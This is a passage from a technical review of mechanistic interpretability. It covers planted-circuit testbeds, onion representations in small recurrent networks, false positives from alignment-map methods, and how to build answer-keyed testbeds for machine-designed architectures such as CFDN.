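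The way the gates close suggested what the small networks were doing. In a large network, each gate closes sharply at a particular position, which freezes a different part of the state for each token. In a small network, all the gates close gradually and at the same time, so each new token enters the same dimensions as the earlier ones but at a smaller scale. The token's magnitude encodes its position, and its direction encodes its identity.

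An invented example with a state of two numbers illustrates the principle. Let token a be the vector (1, 0), b be (0, 1) and c be (−1, 0). The first token has a scale of 1, the second 1/10 and the third 1/100. The sequence "b a c" becomes (0, 1) + (0.1, 0) + (−0.01, 0) = (0.09, 1). To read it back, the network finds the token closest to the state, outputs it, subtracts it, and moves on to the next scale:

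| Output step | State | State divided by the scale | Closest token | State after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.09, 1) | (0.09, 1) | b | (0.09, 0) |
| 2 | (0.09, 0) | (0.9, 0) | a | (−0.01, 0) |
| 3 | (−0.01, 0) | (−1, 0) | c | (0, 0) |

Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to subtract each layer before it can read the next. The network therefore needs its own outputs as inputs to determine what to subtract.

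Suppose the experimenter wants to replace the second token of "b a c", whose state is (0.09, 1), with the second token of the source "a b c", whose state is (0.99, 0.1). The result should be the state of "b b c", which is (−0.01, 1.1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (0.99, 1) and swapping the second gives (0.09, 0.1), and neither is close. Rotating the axes first doesn't help. Changing the second token from a to b adds 0.1 × (−1, 1) to the state, and changing the first token from a to b adds 1 × (−1, 1). Because these changes have the same direction, any subspace that contains one also contains the other, so no swap of a subspace can change the second token and leave the first alone.

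The intervention that does work adds a vector of the right length. To replace the old token at position j, one computes

h′ = h + s(j) · (E(new) − E(old))

In the example, s(2) is 0.1 and the new state is (0.09, 1) + 0.1 × (−1, 1) = (−0.01, 1.1), as required. For the trained GRUs, Csordás and colleagues learned the token vectors E from data and set the scale at position j to s(j) = gγʲ + βj + b, with separate values of g, γ, β and b for each number in the state. This intervention succeeded 87% of the time in networks with 64 numbers in the state. It succeeded only 21% of the time with γ and β fixed at 1, so its success depends heavily on how the scale changes with position.

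Probes, small networks trained to read information out of the state, gave consistent results. Neither a linear nor a multi-layer probe could read the whole sequence from a 64-number state at once, but one designed for onion representations was almost perfect. Small networks may use this code because they lack room. Thirty symbols at nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than 64 dimensions can keep apart, while the onion code needs only 30 directions at different scales.

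Nobody planted this encoding, and the evidence for it comes from interventions alone. The last row of the table shows that a flexible intervention can succeed even when the variable is stored in a quite different way. The magnitude intervention also works on large networks, although their positions have separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues think that the learned scales, which can differ for every number in the state, are flexible enough to imitate gates that close one after another. At 512 numbers, the magnitude intervention scores 95%, against 91% for single-token subspaces, so anyone who had tried only these two and trusted the higher score would have chosen the wrong description.

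It isn't clear how common onion representations are. They suit sequences that the network reads back in order, but they don't let it access an arbitrary position. Only small networks relied on them in these experiments. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar representations could appear in other gated networks, in state-space models and in transformers, but they didn't test this. The representations still worked in 16-bit arithmetic, which rules out the simplest reason to expect them only in theory, that they would need higher numerical precision.

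A planted version would be a useful test because it would remove the ambiguity of a low score. Its makers would know that the second token is there, at one tenth of the scale of the first, and that no subspace contains it alone. A method limited to subspaces should therefore find nothing. If it returned a subspace with a high score, something would be wrong with the method or the score. Ideally, the experimenter would also test a network of the same size that performs the same task with a separate subspace for every position. If a method failed only on the onion network, the encoding would be the cause. If it found onions in both networks, it would be too flexible.

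Building such a pair should not be hard. Csordás and colleagues include a toy implementation of the onion, and Alsmann and colleagues' construction for "yesterday" contains a simple version of it. This construction stores the current and previous bits in one number at different scales, so swapping that number would change both bits.

### Language models without ground truth

The first attempts to apply transformer methods to recurrent language models date from 2024. Paulo and colleagues tested such methods on Mamba and RWKV that year, and most of them worked. Another 2024 study, of indirect object identification (IOI) in Mamba, adapted attribution patching to find a circuit, treating each token position separately. It located a bottleneck at layer 39, where the convolution moves names one position forward. This is consistent with what Arora and colleagues later saw in networks trained only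 on recall. But the IOI study had no known correct circuit to compare its own with, and two methods that agree may share a mistake.

Since then, researchers have gone beyond testing whether the methods run on Mamba and begun to study what their results mean. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for bottlenecks, where too much information has to pass through too few directions. They decomposed the weights of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters into sparsely used parts and found a sharp peak in one of their measures at layer 20. In that layer, they selected the directions whose activations vary most with Δ, the quantity that controls how strongly a token updates the state, and kept those whose removal harmed the model's predictions. Multiplying these activations by 5 or 2 improved performance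 by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, without task-specific training.

The improvement is a practical result whether or not the true mechanism is known. It is weaker evidence that the bottleneck is where Mohan and colleagues place it, because the procedure selected 668 of 768 directions in Mamba (87%), and amplifying nearly everything in a layer can help for reasons unrelated to a bottleneck. They also changed the architecture to remove the problem and retrained it from scratch, with better results on long texts, but they made seven changes together, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. In a network with a planted bottleneck of, say, ten directions, one could check whether the procedure selects those ten.

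Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested whether a common way of locating a circuit gives a unique answer. They studied the "state sink", the tendency of Δ to be large at the start of a text and at line breaks, which makes the model overwrite much of its state. In the original Mamba every channel has its own Δ, while in Mamba-2 the channels are grouped into heads, and all channels in a head share one Δ.

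They identified the channels or heads with an unusually large Δ at the start of a text and at no other type of boundary, and called these specialists. They then suppressed the specialists' output and compared the damage with that from suppressing the same number of other units chosen at random. They measured damage as the increase in loss, in nats, on the first eight tokens. One extra nat means that the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

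In the original Mamba, fixing the input of the output gate at 0 had a much larger effect for the specialist channels than for random ones, by 3.76 nats in the smallest model and 2.13 in the largest. Fixing it at 1 instead raised the difference in the smallest model to 26.6 nats, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the replacement value, as it does for zero ablation in transformers. Still, a probe that reads Δ seemed to find channels that the model relies on.

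This conclusion did not hold in Mamba-2. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, about 5% of the heads are specialists. Jiang and Zhang also selected the heads with the highest activation, a set that shares only 13 of its 254 heads with the specialists. Suppressing this second set did at least as much damage as suppressing the specialists. Either set, tested alone, would have looked like the only circuit.

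They also changed Δ, the signal they had used to find the specialists, while leaving the heads' output in place. This changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. Suppressing the same heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, which at the upper end divides the probability of the correct token by more than a thousand. The model therefore depends on these heads, but apparently not on the variation in Δ used to identify them. The heads also matter beyond the first few tokens. With the specialists suppressed, the model failed all 30 tests of retrieving a fact from a 1,024-token text, all of which it had previously passed.

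Jiang and Zhang registered their predictions in advance. One prediction that failed was that at least three of four other measures of the state sink would pick out roughly the same units as theirs, with an overlap above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15, and chance would give about 0.05. Researchers who use different measures are thus studying largely different parts of the network under the same name.

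Two explanations fit the result for Mamba-2. The first is that the computation may be spread over many heads, so that suppressing either set removes a part the model needs. The second is that suppressing about 250 very active heads may do a lot of damage wherever they are. The comparison with random heads doesn't rule this out, because those heads matched the specialists in number but not in activity. Jiang and Zhang favour the first explanation. They suggest that because all the channels in a head share one Δ, each head has to handle several types of boundary at once, which spreads the work over overlapping sets of heads. Planted Mamba-2 networks could help decide between the two explanations. Researchers could put the computation into a single set of heads, then suppress an unrelated set that is equally active. If this did as much damage as suppressing the planted set, the test would be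 flawed. If it did little damage, there would be more reason to think that the second set in the real model is part of the mechanism.

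## What passing or failing a planted test shows about other networks

Researchers test a method on networks with planted algorithms to decide whether to trust it on networks of the same architecture without planted algorithms. They need a separate argument that the test results apply to those other networks.

### The worst-case argument

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the models in InterpBench are very small and perform one task each, so a method that succeeds on them may still do badly on a large language model. But they regard the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, in which a method that can't find the right circuit in such simple networks won't find it in the most capable language models either.

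If a method fails on planted networks, we can expect it to fail on natural ones only if planted networks are no harder in any respect that matters to the method. This is plausible for size, since a search over a few dozen components is easier than one over thousands. But planting gives networks properties that natural ones lack. Plain EAP, for example, probably came last in the 2024 comparison because the models' gradients were very small. Language models aren't trained until every swap gives the right answer, as those models were, so a failure with this cause predicts little about language models.

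*MIB* provides a more direct counterexample to the worst-case argument. Testing every edge by intervention did worse than chance on its planted model but scored best of the methods compared on GPT-2 small. A defender of the argument could answer that the GPT-2 score measures faithfulness, so the method may have found a circuit that works but isn't the true one. If we accept that answer, the argument can't be checked on any network whose circuit is unknown.

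Gupta and colleagues make an exception to the worst-case argument for sparse autoencoders. They did not evaluate this method because their models have so few features that the results would be hard to interpret. If the argument held for every method, an autoencoder's failure on these models would be easy to interpret. But autoencoders are built to separate many features that are rarely active, so they are not designed for a network with a handful of features that are nearly always active.

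Failing a planted test is weaker evidence against a method if peculiarities of the planted networks can make working methods fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all methods work on natural networks and that 80% of those that don't work also fail the planted test. If only 5% of the working methods fail it, a method that fails has a 6% chance of being a working one. If peculiarities of the planted networks raise that 5% to 40%, the chance is 33%. To look for the cause of a failure, experimenters could train the same circuit into several networks, stop training some of them before they reach perfect IIA, and see whether EAP does better on those. If it does, the failure is stronger evidence of a problem with the training than of a flaw in EAP.

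### Judging swaps by swaps

InterpBench uses interchange interventions to train its models to implement planted circuits, and ACDC searches for circuits with the same interventions. This looks circular and could make the test results misleading.

There is only weak evidence that methods that use swaps have an unfair advantage. Training determines which components matter, but a method still has to find them, and using swaps doesn't guarantee that it will. On *MIB*'s planted model, testing every edge did worse than a method that makes no interventions.

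A blind spot shared by the training and the method would be worse. If swaps can't detect a contribution to the output, such as that of a component whose own output is constant, the training leaves it in the network and the answer key omits it. The method misses it too and still gets a perfect score.

One reply is to compile some of the networks and train others. A compiled network's labels come from its program, not from interventions, so a method that does well only on the trained version of a program is suspect. Another reply is to repeat the checks with different ablations, as Gupta and colleagues did. Mean ablation also misses components whose output is constant, so zero ablation is the more independent check. Some planted circuits looked incomplete under zero ablation.

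Experimenters could also hold out a type of intervention, as they already hold out inputs. They might train with swaps of one variable at a time and test with swaps of several variables, swaps between positions or swaps of subspaces. No one seems to have built a planted testbed this way. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a statistical reason to do it. A score such as IIA is an average over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and it supports claims only about those distributions. If a simple model has ten variables and the experimenter swaps each with probability 0.1, a typical test changes one of them. With probability 0.5 it changes five, which is a much harsher test. An IIA of 100% on single swaps therefore doesn't show that the network matches the simple model when five variables are swapped at once.

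Asiaee also gives margins of error, which papers on interpretability often omit. For n tests, with n fixed in advance, the 95% margin is at most

√( ln(2/0.05) / 2n )

The margin is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 swaps, and narrowing it to one point takes about 18,400 swaps. The formula no longer holds if the experimenter checks the results along the way and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore constructs wider intervals that remain valid whenever the experimenter stops. The experimenter can also concentrate on the interventions most likely to fail, as long as they reweight each result to match the original distribution. That would suit a held-out test, which is meant to find failures that training didn't cover.

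### More than one right answer

An answer key can be correct and still omit other correct answers. Besides the rival circuits already mentioned, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Duplicate components also cause this problem. For example, if two heads compute the same value and a later layer can use either, a circuit with either head works, but scoring against a key that lists only one head counts the other as an error. Strict training on random subsets of unused components makes such duplicates less likely. A compiler avoids them if the program contains none.

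Alignment maps make the problem worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what follows if an alignment map may be any reversible function of a layer's activations, instead of only a rotation. They consider interventions whose values come from runs on real inputs, as in ordinary interchange interventions. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

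- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer has a different activation for every input, so it loses no information.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

An invented example shows how an unrestricted map can do this. A network reads two bits and outputs 1 if both are 1. A rival algorithm first computes V, which is 1 if the bits differ, and then outputs 1 if V is 0 and the first bit is 1. The algorithm's answers are always right, but suppose the network never computes V. The experimenter can still map each activation to a pair of labels, the value of V and the name of the input. The activation for input 10 becomes (1, "10"), and the activation for 11 becomes (0, "11").

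With 10 as the base and 11 as the source, swapping V gives (0, "10"), a pair that no input produces. The experimenter can translate this pair back into any unused activation, including one from which the network outputs 1. The rival algorithm also predicts 1, because V is now 0 and the first bit is 1. The prediction is correct only because of how the experimenter chose the map.

Such maps exist in theory, and Sutter and colleagues found that gradient descent can learn them. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the IOI task, using an algorithm with one variable that records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA in randomly initialized models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, since an untrained model can't solve the task. With rotations, the largest model's IIA rose during training roughly in step with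 its accuracy, and came close to 100% only at the end.

The choice of map also affected which layers appeared to implement the algorithm. In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the earlier ones, while the flexible, non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores in all three.

This problem has two limits. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on IOI with one set of names and tested it with another, the IIA was low. A map that has memorised how to produce the right answers should fail in this way, so experimenters can check for memorisation by holding out values as well as whole inputs. The theorem also doesn't cover sites that lose information. For example, the state of the sign-flipping parity network is +1 after both 0, 0 and 1, 1, so no map, however flexible, can recover the first bit from it. Some questions about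 a recurrent network planted with an algorithm that discards information therefore have only one right answer.

### Subspaces that work for the wrong reason

Restricting the search to linear subspaces doesn't prevent all false findings. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that returns its input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, while the first also holds x but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

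With 3 as the base and 7 as the source, the hidden units are (3, 0, 3) and (7, 0, 7). Suppose the experimenter swaps the average of the first two units, which is their diagonal direction. The average is 1.5 in the base and 3.5 in the source, so the swap adds 2 to each unit and gives (5, 2, 3). The output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as if the experimenter had swapped the third unit. Swapping either of the first two units alone leaves the output at 3. The diagonal swap changes the output because the first unit, which has no effect on the output, differs between the inputs, and the swap carries that difference into the second unit, which is normally zero. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

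They found the same effect in GPT-2 small on IOI. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns by gradient descent which subspace to swap, to look for a direction that holds the order of the names. They searched the hidden activations of the eighth layer's MLP, which earlier research had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream, through which the signal must pass. They then tested each direction by removing the part that doesn't affect the output of the weights that read it. In the MLP, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on that output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average after the swap.

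| Site | Swap of the whole site | Swap of the learned direction | Same direction without the ignored part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Removing the ignored part of the learned direction barely changes the direction's effect in the residual stream. In the MLP, removing it eliminates most of the effect, even though the ignored part has no effect on its own.

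Makelov and colleagues point out that one can rotate the hidden layer of the three-unit network so that the diagonal becomes the unit that carries the signal, and the other two become the disconnected and dormant units. So the weights don't determine which direction is the true one, even though somebody wrote them all by hand. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, which is a reason to prefer one description over the other. An answer key for subspaces therefore depends on what the testbed's makers count as a separate component, and they should state this.

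Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation. They propose a test that doesn't depend on it, which compares the effect of a learned part with the effect of swapping the whole site. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole site only if the rest of the site has an opposite effect. In the MLP row of the table, that opposite effect would have to be about 55 points.

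Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the way DAS is usually trained, with a loss that keeps rewarding larger effects. On a film review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, swapping a single learned direction in the last state before the output moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When they trained DAS to match the true size of the effect, most of the excess disappeared. Inside the networks, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole site at most sites, including some where the whole-site swap had no significant effect.

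One could run such a search on a planted network, at sites that the answer key excludes, and count how often it reports something. Compiled networks would make this too easy, since an unused Tracr layer writes nothing and leaves the search no variation to exploit. Networks from strict training are a better test, but the strictness loss acts on whole components, so an unused head could contain two directions whose effects cancel. A search that returned one of them would be wrong about the circuit, even though that direction can affect the output.

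### Negative controls

Searching at an unused site is a negative control, a test in which a method should find nothing. Searching an untrained network is another. The non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues fail this second control completely, because they find the IOI algorithm in untrained networks. Passing it may be weak evidence for a method, though, because untrained networks give poor answers, which can keep scores low whether or not the method can tell one mechanism from another.

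A network that uses a rival algorithm is a stricter control, because it also solves the task. For example, one algorithm for adding three numbers starts with the first two, and another starts with the last two. If the base input is [1, 3, 5] and the source input is [4, 5, 6], replacing the base's partial sum with the source's gives 9 + 5 = 14 in the first algorithm and 1 + 11 = 12 in the second. Experimenters could plant each algorithm in half of the networks and test every network for both. A method's false positive rate is the share of networks in which it finds the algorithm that wasn't planted. The two algorithms must give different outputs after at least one swap, as these do. This test would not work for two parity networks, one that stores a full count and one that stores a single bit, if the only evidence is whether the output is odd or even.

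Showing that a method rarely makes false findings takes many networks. If it makes none in 20 independent networks, its false-finding rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 networks, again with no false findings.

Rival algorithms also offer a practical way to decide how flexible an alignment map should be, a choice for which Sutter and colleagues see no principled method. On a testbed with rivals, one could make the map more flexible step by step and stop before it starts to find algorithms that are absent. That level of flexibility would suit the encodings in the testbed, but a natural network that stores its variables as magnitudes might need a more flexible map, in which case the search would miss them.

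### A trained network that matches a written program

Planted tests would matter less if naturally trained networks never contained similar programs. In earlier studies, transformers that learned sorting and parity mostly found shortcuts instead. However, *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, 2026 conference on knowledge representation, KR) reports a case in which a trained transformer came to match a program.

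The task is to add 1 to a binary number, for example turning 1011 into 1100. The program is written in B-RASP, the Boolean version of RASP, and computes three variables for each output bit. The first is the input bit at the same place. The second is the carry, which is 1 if all lower bits are 1. The third is the output, which is 1 if exactly one of the other two is 1. For the second bit from the left in 1011, the input bit is 0 and the carry is 1, so the output is 1.

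Lu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of all 16-bit numbers. It had memorised them after about 1,800 steps but didn't solve the other half until about step 18,600, a delay known as grokking. At checkpoints during training, the researchers used DAS to look for each variable in a single direction. IIA stayed near chance (0.5) until about step 12,500 and exceeded 0.95 by step 18,600. The input bit aligned first, then the carry, then the output, the same order in which the program computes them. As expected from the program, the input bit was clearest in the first attention layer, and the carry and output were clearest in the first and second MLPs.

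A sparse autoencoder, trained without reference to the program, found a feature for each variable in a similar direction. The negative controls replaced the program's output rule with "and" or "or", or used an untrained network:

| Variable | Correct program | "And" as output rule | "Or" as output rule | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Carry | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
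| Output | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The two columns for wrong rules are hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of IIA, which compares the network's output with the program's output after a swap. In random 16-bit numbers the carry is usually 0, so the correct rule and "or" give the same output bit about 94% of the time. A network that follows the correct rule should therefore score far above 0.54 against "or". With "and", the score for the input bit should fall to about 0.44, because the program's answer is usually wrong. Lu and colleagues attribute the unchanged 0.98 to having altered only the output rule, but under their definition every score depends on that rule. Unless the sampling or the scoring differed from the description, these controls can't show that the method rejects wrong programs. The untrained control and the rise during training don't have this problem.

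Even with that doubt, the study is evidence that ordinary training can arrive at a written program, at least for a short program in a small network. If such networks were added to a testbed as natural examples with known answers, they couldn't provide an independent test of DAS, because most of the causal evidence for their mechanism comes from DAS.

The result also covers only transformers. An LSTM, a GRU and a Mamba model of the same size got at most 7% of the unseen 16-bit numbers entirely right. Lu and colleagues explain this with a theorem that a recurrent network needs at least on the order of 2¹⁶ distinct states for the task. But 16 binary digits are enough to distinguish 2¹⁶ states, and each of these networks had a hidden dimension of more than 200. A shortage of states therefore can't explain the failure, and a different training recipe might produce recurrent networks that allow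 the same comparison.

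## Building testbeds for architectures designed by machines

People designed all the architectures in the tests described so far, and other researchers had studied most of them for years. An architecture produced by an automated search may have parts that nobody has examined individually. Whether existing tests apply to it depends on how much of it is new.

### What machines have designed

Some searches only arrange parts that people supplied. *Puzzle* (2024) describes models of 49 and 51 billion parameters whose layouts were found by search, so machine-chosen designs already exist at the scale of practical language models. *Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trained transformer and searches for the layers that most need full attention. Its two-billion-parameter model keeps full attention in only two layers. *STAR* (2024) evolves designs in a wider space that also includes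 how the input modulates each operation and how an operation mixes tokens and channels.

Language models now also write the code for new layers. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) presents Genesys, a system that produced 1,162 designs. Genesys stores each design as a tree of code units and makes new designs by replacing a unit or joining units from two parents, such as Mamba-2 and GPT. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), first known as "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", reports 1,773 experiments with the ASI-Arch system. These took about 20,000 GPU-hours and gave 105 designs that beat the human-designed baselines at 340 million parameters. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives the same counts of experiments and designs, so it probably covers the same search.

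Most of this is recombination of known parts. ASI-Arch's strongest designs send each token through several known kinds of path and add gates that set how much each path contributes. One of them, PathGateFusionNet, first splits the weight between copying the token and processing its context, then splits the context share among a short-range path, a long-range path and a recurrent memory. When Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the origins of the design ideas, it attributed only 6.6% of those in the best 105 designs to the system's own originality, compared with 10.1% across all designs. It attributed the rest to published papers or the system's earlier experiments.

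Systems that design architectures are becoming more common. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) evolves small image classifiers. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs an initial architecture and a space of possible changes to it, and a conventional algorithm searches that space. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) has a language model propose several distinct designs at a time within fixed constraints.

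AI systems did much of the research in one example from October 2026. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, proposed, reviewed, coded and tested changes to a recurrent layer over 80 rounds, while people chose the problem, the scoring and the budget. These figures are self-reported, as are those for the other systems.

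### A new update rule

The best design from that search, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), changes how a recurrent layer updates its memory. Its human-designed starting point, Gated DeltaNet-2, stores associations between keys and values in a matrix. At each token, the layer looks up the current key, compares the result with the current value, and corrects the matrix by the error. CFDN adds a context vector that contributes equally to every lookup. The two memories predict the value together, and the layer corrects the context vector first. Without gates and scaling factors, the update is:

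```
error           = value − (matrix prediction + c · context)
context         ← context + c · error
remaining error = value − (matrix prediction + c · context)
matrix          ← matrix + address × remaining error
```

In an invented example, both memories are empty and the layer stores the value 10 under some key. The address is the key times 0.8, and c is 0.6. The real design keeps c below 0.36, but a larger value makes the effect easier to see. The error is 10, so the context becomes 6. The remaining error is 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 6.4, and the matrix entry becomes 0.8 × 6.4 = 5.12. Looking up the same key then gives 0.8 × 5.12 + 0.6 × 6 ≈ 7.7, while an unrelated key gets 3.6 from the context alone. The table compares this order with correcting the matrix first.

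| Corrected first | Context | Matrix entry | Lookup of the stored key | Lookup of an unrelated key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context (CFDN) | 6 | 5.12 | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| Matrix | 2.16 | 8 | 7.7 | 1.3 |

Both orders return the same answer for the stored key but divide the information differently. During the search, a version that corrected the matrix first improved language modelling but weakened retrieval and common-sense reasoning, and one of the agents then reversed the order. At 1.3 billion parameters, CFDN scored better than Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category, though sometimes only slightly (67.29% against 66.86% on synthetic retrieval).

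CFDN is closer to a new primitive than ASI-Arch's routers are, but it still resembles its parent. Liu and colleagues point out that the two corrections can be merged into a single update of one larger memory matrix, with the context as an extra row. None of the designs described here departs from its predecessors as far as attention did from recurrence.

A compiler or an alignment map would have to deal with the following parts of one CFDN head:

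| Part | Size | What to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | 128 numbers each | Each passes through a short convolution, so it may carry information from earlier tokens |
| Decay, erase and write gates | 128 numbers each | They control the memory and may depend on a variable without storing it |
| Context vector | 128 numbers | It has no decay of its own and reaches every lookup |
| Matrix | 128 × 128 numbers | What a lookup returns depends on the query |
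| Error and remaining error | 128 numbers each | One is a multiple of the other, so they hold nearly the same information |
| Learned reference point and weighting | Fixed after training | They are the same for every input, so a compiler must set them but no swap can reveal them |
| Output | 128 numbers | It passes through normalisation and a gate |

Within a single head, whatever the layer writes to the context vector also goes into the matrix, and vice versa, because both corrections are nonzero multiples of the same error. A planted algorithm therefore cannot use one head to keep a variable that every lookup needs in the context vector and the values of individual keys separately in the matrix.

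Planted variables can be separated more cleanly by dividing both memories according to the 128 numbers in the value. Each number has its own entry in the context vector and its own column in the matrix, and these don't interact with the entries and columns of the other numbers during the update. One variable could therefore use the first 64 numbers and another the remaining 64. To swap a variable, the experimenter would replace both its entries in the context vector and its columns in the matrix. An experimenter who followed the names "context" and "matrix" and put one variable in each would be trying to train a circuit that the layer cannot implement.

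### A building procedure

Nobody seems to have published a complete procedure for building a testbed for a new architecture. The procedure below combines published techniques, most of which researchers have tried only on transformers.

1. Extract the computational graph. Genesys does part of this automatically, because it builds every design as a tree. Cheng and colleagues prove that such a tree exists for any block composed of functions whose inputs and outputs have the same type. Their system also checks that no position uses later tokens and that no parameters go unused. However, the units follow the code that a language model happened to write, and nobody has shown that they are good units for describing circuits. The graph also depends on the implementation. If the code for CFDN merges the two corrections, the remaining error never appears as a separate quantity.

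2. List the sites. Intervention software for recurrent networks exists, but choosing the sites is still manual work. One can at least check that the list is complete. If the experimenter swaps everything that carries information past step t, the network must continue exactly as if it had read the source up to t and the base afterwards. In CFDN this means swapping both memories and the recent inputs to the convolutions, in every layer. Any difference in the output reveals a missing path.

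3. Choose programs that the architecture can express. For new designs there is usually no theory to consult, though the equations can sometimes settle a case. In CFDN, each correction multiplies one component of the combined memory by a number between 0 and 1, and the decay multiplies each row by a positive number. It follows, with some algebra, that the update has only positive eigenvalues. By the theorem of Grazzi and colleagues, a network of such layers cannot compute parity on inputs of every length. A more suitable program might look up a value and add a shift, so that "K 4 M 7 +2 M" gives 7 + 2 = 9. If the experimenter swaps in the shift from an input with "+5", the answer should become 12.

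4. Plant the programs by strict training. This has worked for small transformers, but no published work seems to have tried it on a recurrent state, let alone on a machine-designed layer.

5. Compile a few programs where someone can derive the blocks. For CFDN, the delta rule is a good start because it already stores and retrieves values by key. A compiler would have to correct for what each write leaves out, such as the missing 2.3 in the example above. At the design's initial weighting, with the gates fully open, the shortfall is under 1%. Sah's arithmetic circuit shows that one can set the weights of a related layer by hand, but that circuit doesn't use the layer's memory.

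6. Add negative controls, such as rival programs for the same task and sites that the circuit doesn't use. Researchers have run controls like these on transformers, but not on planted recurrent networks.

7. Score the interpretability methods against the answer key. There are established measures for this. The experimenter should plant the same programs in transformers as well, because a method that fails on both may simply be unable to handle the program.

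8. Repeat the process when the design changes. ASI-Arch's instructions to its designer require every new layer to keep the same inputs and outputs, so code that treats a layer as a unit would run on all its designs. The list of sites inside the layer would need revising each time. No one seems to have transferred a testbed from one design to the next.

### Cost

InterpBench gives a rough idea of how much compute a testbed needs. At the one to eight GPU-hours per model that Gupta and colleagues report, its 86 models take about 90 to 690 GPU-hours. These models are very small, and the figure leaves out failed runs. In the later attempt to extend InterpBench, only eight of 29 trained networks reproduced their programs on new inputs. At that rate, 86 usable networks would take about 310 runs, or 310 to 2,500 GPU-hours if failed runs take as long as successful ones.

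Larger circuits take more compute to train. *MIB*'s model took 70 hours, on a faster GPU. Recurrent networks would also take more compute, because the training has to include swaps at many time steps. Choosing sites and writing programs adds further work, for which no figures exist.

Still, one suite takes little compute compared with the search for an architecture. If no runs failed, it would take between 0.4% and 3.4% of ASI-Arch's 20,000 GPU-hours, though the GPUs may differ. Suites for all 105 of its best designs would take 9,000 to 72,000 GPU-hours, which could be several times as much as the search.

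### Designs that change too fast

In its first stage, ASI-Arch spent an average of fewer than six GPU-hours on each candidate. A suite of 86 planted networks would take 15 to 120 times as many GPU-hours, so testing every candidate is impractical. But very few candidates go further. Xu and colleagues trained five designs at 1.3 billion parameters and Liu and colleagues trained one, so testbeds could be built only for designs that reach this stage.

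Researchers may also be able to build testbeds for families of designs. The best ASI-Arch designs mostly combine gates and convolutions, and a Genesys mutation replaces only part of the tree. If a method has passed tests on the unchanged units, researchers may only need to replant the circuits that use the new unit. This would save a lot of work, but it assumes that a unit behaves the same way in different surroundings. Training can move a computation from one part of a layer to another, as it apparently did in Mamba, where the convolution did work that theory had assigned to a separate layer. Building complete suites for a few designs would show how often this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

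### No natural division into components

One can divide CFDN into parts after working through its equations. Routers are harder to divide because a path's importance depends on the input. If the router gives a path almost no weight on some input, swapping that path's output changes almost nothing, even if the path is essential on other inputs. An answer key would have to specify when each path belongs to the circuit and include the router's decision as a separate variable.

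Some routers also make it harder to keep the rest of the network out of the circuit. HierGateNet, another of ASI-Arch's best designs, sets a learned minimum weight for its paths so that training doesn't shut any of them off. Strict training therefore can't use the router to close an unused path, and has to keep that path's output from affecting the network's output instead.

JetBlock, the recurrent layer in Jet-Nemotron, poses a different problem because its convolution calculates the filter from the input and then applies it to the values. An ordinary convolution applies the same filter to every input. Gu and colleagues designed JetBlock themselves, but a search could easily produce something similar. In an invented example, the base input has values 2 and 4 and a filter that averages them, which gives 3. The source input has values 6 and 10 and a filter that keeps only the second, which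 gives 10. Replacing the base's output with the source's gives 10, replacing only the filter gives 4, and replacing only the values gives 8. An answer key that named just "the convolution" would not specify which of these swaps a method should find.

### Testbeds built by AI systems

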